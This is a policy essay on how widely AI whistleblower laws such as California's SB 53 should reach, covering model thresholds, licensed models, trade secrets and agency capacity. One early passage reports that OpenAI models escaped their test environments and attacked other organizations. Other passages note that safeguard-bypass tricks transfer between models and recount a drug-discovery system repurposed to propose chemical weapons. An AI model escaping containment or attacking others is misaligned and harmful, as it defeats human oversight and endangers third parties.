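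Developers' staff also know how carefully their company tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. In 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing said the company had cut it from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. A customer would see only the finished product and any test results OpenAI chose to publish.

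The developer's staff may know much less about how a model behaves after another company adds its own instructions, data and safeguards. Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already prevented many of the images Copilot Designer produced (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Someone who tested the model only through ChatGPT would have missed many of those images. The GSA team found that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests in "unguarded configurations", so the danger depends partly on which safeguards a deployer leaves in place.

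The data and tools that a deployer connects to a model also affect how well it works. Elsa, the FDA's assistant, could not open many of the documents that reviewers needed, and it did better when a reviewer supplied the files. Anthropic could have tested Claude thoroughly without discovering either fact, because both depended on how the FDA had set up Elsa.

A cloud host can also see who is using a model and how much. Microsoft's internal data showed that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 2023 Hamas attack. The data did not show which OpenAI models the military used. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, which was buying access through Microsoft. The people who act on a system's output may be the only ones to see its mistakes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press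 that he had seen targeting errors caused by faulty machine translation, though it is unclear whether an OpenAI model produced the translations.

A developer may know little about its model's role in a particular incident. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a US military system made by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in one strike.

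These reports suggest that Anthropic's staff might be unable to report a problem with Claude's role in a strike like this one. A Palantir engineer or a military analyst with access to Maven's records would be better placed to find out what the model had done. The reports do not establish that Claude contributed to this strike, or that any employee warned about it.

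## What are the reasons for covering more models, or fewer?

Lawmakers usually limit AI safety rules to the largest models to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. That reason is much weaker for whistleblower protection, because a company can comply by not punishing employees who report. Concerns that reports could expose trade secrets or overload agencies are more serious, but they depend more on who receives the reports than on who built the model.

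### Safety duties and bans on retaliation

Companies must spend money to meet a safety duty even if nothing goes wrong. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it annually. A ban on retaliation requires no such work. Bullock and Arnold point out that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act "imposes no affirmative obligations" and doesn't stop companies from releasing products. They suggest this may be why Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, who both favor light regulation, welcomed whistleblower bills such as SB 53.

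The ban does cost employers money once a worker has made a report. Suppose an engineer at a start-up with twelve employees warns the state about a dangerous model, and a month later the start-up wants to dismiss the engineer for missing deadlines. If the engineer sues, the start-up may have to prove that it would have dismissed them without the report, and it will need lawyers even if it wins. But the total cost of such disputes depends mainly on how many employers the law applies to. A company that already has to protect reports about its own models doesn't need a new department to handle a report about a competitor's.

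An employer may also have little reason to punish an employee for criticizing another company's model, in which case the protection hardly burdens the employer. But a cloud company that earns money by hosting the model does have a reason to punish the critic.

Reporting channels fall between the two, because a company has to run them whether or not anyone uses them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that covering contractors and other outsiders would make developers more accountable but would also cost more, since it might require extra channels and legal arrangements.

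The same report recommends choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of each rule, rather than one threshold for all of them. A compute threshold makes sense for a duty to publish safety documents, because it spares companies with smaller models the expense. Whistleblower protection is meant to get information to people who can act on it, and a compute threshold only keeps some of that information from them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about the bill as introduced, similarly recommends protecting reports about any AI system capable of the listed harms, and using spending on compute only to decide how elaborate a company's internal reporting process must be.

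A threshold can still be a sensible way to choose which *employers* to bind, as in SB 53, without limiting which models their workers may report on.

### Dangers that arise in use

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. His objection was about safety duties, but it applies to whistleblowing too. A model that is harmless when it writes restaurant menus can be dangerous when it advises chemical plant operators, and the plant's staff are more likely than the developer's to notice the danger.

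*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that developers alone cannot fully understand their technology's risks. Shane Jones's complaint about Copilot Designer and the uncertainty over Claude's role in Maven suggest the same thing. The report also notes that a trick for getting around one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models. If a tester finds a trick that works on both their employer's model and a competitor's, a law limited to the employer's own models would protect only the part of the tester's disclosure about the employer's model.

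Supporters of narrow coverage can reply that other laws already deal with dangers that come from how a model is used. For example, medical regulators oversee hospitals, and a nurse can report a breach of their rules. Relying on other laws works well for familiar hazards that they address, but less well for new ones.

They can also reply that the danger of a model helping someone build a weapon depends mostly on the model's abilities, which the developer's own tests may reveal first. A law that covers only developers would therefore miss fewer reports about that danger than about failures such as a model mismanaging an electricity grid. The AI Whistleblower Initiative gives the grid failure as an example of a disaster that could cause over $1 billion in damage without fitting any kind of harm listed in SB 53.

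### What workers can find out about a model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that foundation models can run inside applications without users knowing. An insurance clerk whose claims software starts producing false medical histories may not know whether the software company trained the model, paid to use another company's or modified a free one. If protection depended on who trained the model, the clerk could not tell whether the law would protect them for reporting the problem.

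A compute threshold adds to the problem, because outsiders seldom know how much computation went into training a model. The report also warns against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York that left that decision to companies, after which "null compliance" was widespread.

The usual reply is that a worker needs only reasonable grounds for a belief about a model's size or origin. This is a good answer for a famous model if researchers have published estimates of the scale of its training, but it is less helpful for an obscure model, because the worker has no basis for a belief either way.

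Workers also need to know whether they are protected before they report. LawAI worries that SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds will deter people from reporting because the harm from a new risk is so hard to predict. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". If protection also depends on the model's size, workers have to estimate a second figure.

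### Small models and small developers

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies, which Anthropic considered less likely to develop powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, disagreed. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model.

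The associations' larger members had a commercial interest in extending the rules to smaller rivals, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had made the same point about DeepSeek. The associations opposed broader whistleblower protection, but if small developers can build dangerous models, there is good reason to protect people who report on those models.

The committee also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system, which normally penalized toxic molecules, to reward them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The experiment showed that a specialized system can suggest ways to make a chemical weapon, although someone would still have to make the chemicals. Such a system would probably not count as a foundation model under SB 53, because it is not designed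 for general output. The AI Whistleblower Initiative makes the same criticism, with specialized biology models as its example.

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, because it leaves out the computing power that developers increasingly use when a model answers questions. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, makes training compute harder to count.

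The gravest risks may come from a few companies' models. That would justify imposing most safety duties on those companies, but not protecting only their staff, because thousands of other businesses use these models, and employees there may see them fail.

### Buying a model instead of training one

A law that covers only an employer's own models leaves a gap when the employer licenses a model from another company. A company could create this gap deliberately by moving its training into an affiliate and licensing back the finished model, because the parent company's employees would then be reporting on another company's model. Congress had to close a similar gap for subsidiaries in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warned of related tactics, such as splitting training across several smaller models to keep each one below the threshold.

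Few companies would rearrange their model training just to be free to punish whistleblowers, because they would save little by doing so. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A worker can also sue for damages, but even a large award would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The gap in coverage matters mainly because companies license models for ordinary commercial reasons, and their employees lose protection even if no one intended that.

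### Clear limits for employers

The three business groups also wanted a "brightline threshold" for what workers may report. They argued that people who experiment with new technology often disagree about what is risky, so a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" leaves employers unsure what it covers. Such wording can also be a problem for workers. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), experts disagree so much about AI risk that a "substantial and specific" danger may be hard to prove. The paper describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help workers but give employers an even vaguer rule.

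A compute threshold does not solve this problem, because a worker who reports on a frontier model must still have grounds to believe that it is dangerous. The threshold also does not always settle which models count. California's is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model, and *More on SB 53* says the act is unclear about changes made by third parties. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* considers the act too narrow, but also finds it unclear because it lacks comprehensive definitions of an employer, an employee and a protected disclosure.

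Employers need a clear limit on which models are covered for duties that require advance planning, such as running an anonymous reporting channel. Under a ban on retaliation, an employer that is unsure whether a report is protected can treat it as protected. This has little downside for the employer unless it has an independent reason to discipline the worker.

### Trade secrets

Companies fear that more whistleblowers will mean more leaks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, many more might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers would invest less in research if competitors could quickly get the results. Publicizing a model's dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

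A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Wrongfully revealing one can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution under federal or state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from both for confidential reports of suspected violations to officials or lawyers, and for court filings under seal.

Many reports would not need this immunity, because they would contain no secrets. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a company's testing methods, which may be a trade secret, from the finding that a model is dangerous, which may not be. If an engineer at cloud company A finds that company B's model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, the engineer can describe the prompts and answers without handing over the model's weights. But if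 the evidence is in a confidential safety report that B shared with A, the engineer may have to reveal some of B's secrets.

The Institute's solution is to protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. A competitor would then gain nothing by hiring an employee to bring it the weights, since the law would not protect that disclosure. Wilson and colleagues cite a precedent for sharing secrets this way, a federal rule on hazardous chemicals that makes employers disclose trade secrets to people who investigate accidents or audit safety, but lets employers require confidentiality agreements.

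Even with a confidential channel, several problems remain. For example, B could sue the engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because the federal immunity does not cover such reports. Wilson and colleagues would extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. Only Congress can do this fully, since a state cannot grant immunity from a federal claim.

The government also has to keep the secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that giving officials sensitive commercial information carries little risk, but only if the government can assure companies that its security is good. The business groups that criticized SB 53 warned that California's emergency services office would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries. If a hacker stole B's secrets from the agency, B would bear the loss even though its own security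 had not failed.

An employee's internal report about a flaw in another company's model could give that company's secrets to a competitor. For example, a company that hosts a supplier's model may let only a few engineers see the model's weights and confidential documents, and a report from one of them could reveal that information to managers who weren't allowed to see it. Internal reports about the employer's own model don't carry this risk, because the secrets stay inside the company that owns them.

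A report to B avoids that danger because B already knows its own secrets, but most of the US laws do not protect reports made only to B.

The table shows what could happen if A's engineer included B's trade secrets in a report.

| Who receives the report | Could a competitor learn B's secrets? | Does the federal immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A government official, in confidence | Only if the agency leaks them or someone steals them | Yes, for a suspected violation of law |
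| The engineer's lawyer, in confidence | Only if the lawyer leaks them or someone steals them | Yes, for a suspected violation of law |
| A manager at A | Yes, if A competes with B | No |
| B itself | No | No, but B already has the secrets |
| A journalist | Yes | No |

Wilson and colleagues found few specific cases in which a whistleblower had harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In those cases, they write, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. At Theranos, for example, whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. Revealing an AI company's secrets may do more harm, because a thief with a copy of a model's weights has most of what is needed to run the model. Wilson and colleagues also mention how cheap it can be to steal a model. A law can therefore reasonably restrict who may receive weights and technical methods, and the restriction can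 be the same whether or not the employer built the model.

Secrecy harms the public as well. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes intellectual property protection as a major barrier to holding companies accountable for their algorithms, because it often hides crucial information.

### Reports that agencies cannot assess

An agency with few AI experts could miss a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that some incident-reporting systems in other fields had defined incidents so broadly that they risked "drowning signal in noise". It recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. This advice was about reports of harm that had already happened, but a whistleblower office could have the same problem.

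The AI Whistleblower Initiative replied that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, could make the reports SB 53 was meant to cover. This is a good answer for a law that binds a few developers, even if their employees may also report on other companies' models. It does not work for a law that binds every employer that uses AI, because millions of workers could then make reports.

However, lawmakers can protect a worker without requiring an agency to investigate every report. California's emergency services office can already choose whether to investigate incident reports from the public. An agency could prioritize reports about weapons and loss of control over complaints about wrong answers, and the people who made those complaints would still keep any legal protection they had. The Initiative also suggests an advisory service to help workers judge how serious a risk is before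 they report it, which could reduce the number of weak reports.

Agencies also need expertise. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, describes a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report that California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert, and they hope SB 53 will force the state to develop its own expertise.

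Even an expert agency might be unable to act on a report. LawAI writes that California's emergency services office has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Covering fewer models would reduce the number of reports, but it would not give either office more authority to act on them.

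Experience in other industries suggests that whistleblower programs' resources matter. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programs work better if they have enough staff and money, allow anonymous reports, and offer whistleblowers advice, protection and financial rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can assess reports and punish companies, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold.

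### Does general employment law already suffice?

The three business groups objected that SB 53 rewrote California's whistleblower law "for just one industry", and said the existing law was already robust. Bullock and Arnold partly agreed. They told the state's working group that an AI law protecting only reports of violations would probably be redundant, because section 1102.5 already protects those reports. They said a new law would be useful if it also protected reports of danger.

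The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects workers who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. The business groups were wrong to write that it already protects those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A worker who wants to use the act to report a dangerous model has to connect the danger to fraud or a securities breach. Wilson and colleagues describe OpenAI employees who complained to the SEC in 2024, arguing that the company misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments. On that theory, employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have nothing to report.

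State courts offer whistleblowers limited help. In 44 states, an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates public policy, but Wilson and colleagues say courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation.

The case for relying on general law is stronger in Illinois and New York, whose general statutes already protect reports of danger. An AI-specific law could still help there, because workers are more likely to know about it. The Institute for Law & AI expects that even people who are already protected would be more willing to come forward after hearing about a clear new statute. Congress has often supplemented the general law, and Katyal counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes besides the one for government employees.

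### What can pass

The Institute described the first version of SB 53 as "clearly drafted to minimize controversy" rather than to protect whistleblowers as fully as possible. That approach seems to have worked, since Newsom signed the bill after vetoing the broader SB 1047. But the veto is poor evidence that broad whistleblower protection makes a bill harder to pass, because SB 1047 would also have required audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed heavy penalties. Newsom also objected in his veto message to the bill's focus on large, expensive models.

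The final changes to SB 53 are better evidence. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower chapter but kept the term "foundation model", which covers models of any size. This suggests that opponents cared more about how many people could report than about which models they could report on, although legislators may have kept the term by accident. Gandhi, too, objected to protecting too many people.

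The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers far more AI and far more employers than SB 53, yet Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition to it in mid-2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, quotes a letter in which the National Whistleblower Center and other groups called for protecting people who "develop and deploy AI systems". Despite broad support, the bill remains in committee.

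Supporters of a narrow law can reasonably say that it protects some people while a better bill waits, but legislators may then treat the subject as settled. In November 2025, SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said he had no plans to update it, and Illinois and Connecticut have since copied much of it. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) makes a similar case for federal law. It asks Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a minimum standard, in addition to state protections.

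### Four ways to draft the scope

The table compares four designs for protecting reports of danger. The four cases are the same as before: A's frontier model (Case 1), A's smaller model (Case 2), B's model at A (Case 3) and B's model at D, a company that trains no models (Case 4).

| Reports the law protects | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the employer's own frontier models | Yes | No | No | No | Many serious warnings go unprotected |
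| Reports on any model that a frontier developer builds or uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Suppliers' secrets need extra safeguards |
| Reports on any AI system at any employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many more employers face possible lawsuits, and agencies may receive many more reports |
| Reports on any serious public danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the danger must come from the employer's own conduct | The law affects every industry, so more of them may oppose it |

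Covering only the employer's own frontier models is the easiest rule for an employer to apply, because it knows which models it trained and roughly how much computation they took. But the results can be arbitrary. Suppose a tester finds that a frontier model and a smaller model distilled from it both give useful help with making a nerve agent. The employer could not punish the tester for reporting the frontier model but could for reporting the smaller one, even if the smaller one was the one about to go on sale.

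**Any model that a frontier developer builds or uses.** This design binds only a few employers but lets their workers report on other companies' models. SB 53's wording comes close to it. A clearer version could read:

> A frontier developer shall not retaliate against a worker for telling a permitted recipient about a danger from an AI model that the frontier developer builds, modifies, stores, uses or offers to others. The worker must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger to public health or safety is specific and substantial. This protection applies whoever built the model, however much computing power its training took, and whether or not anyone has broken a law or the frontier developer has contributed to the danger. The permitted recipients are the attorney general, federal authorities, people at the frontier developer who can investigate or address the danger, and the company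 that built the model. A worker who reveals another company's trade secret is protected only if they do so in confidence to a government recipient, a lawyer or the secret's owner.

"Worker" would include contractors. "AI model" is broader than "foundation model", so it would cover a drug-discovery system as well as a chatbot. The second paragraph would settle the main doubts about SB 53. It would also protect an employee who finds a grave danger in a competitor's model, even if the employer uses that model only to summarize documents. The last paragraph would let a worker warn the company that built the model, but not pass that company's secrets to a competitor.

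The draft has a large gap if the biggest cloud companies are not frontier developers. A legislature could close it by also binding companies that sell access to another company's frontier model. That would protect a cloud engineer like the one in Case 4 without binding every bank and hospital that buys access.

A law could cover any AI system at any employer, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes closest to this design. Workers don't need to know who built a system or how large it is to be protected, and a bank's employees have the same protection as an AI developer's. But such a law has to define AI, which can lead to disputes about ordinary software that contains AI. It also binds many small businesses, which may never receive a report but would need legal advice if they did. A legislature could limit the expense by requiring only large employers to run internal reporting channels.

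A law can protect reports of **any serious public danger**, whether or not it involves AI, as the general laws of Illinois, New York and Britain do. Nobody then has to argue about whether a program counts as AI, and the law doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a similar "substantial and specific" standard for AI legislation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) also recommends protecting reports of danger however the harm might come about, and says that lawmakers could add its recommendations to an existing general law.

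Case 4 depends on whether the law requires the danger to come from the employer's own conduct, as Illinois and New York do. Legislators could protect more bank employees by leaving out that requirement. A general law also doesn't give workers an office that understands AI, so the state would still need to create one or train an existing agency.
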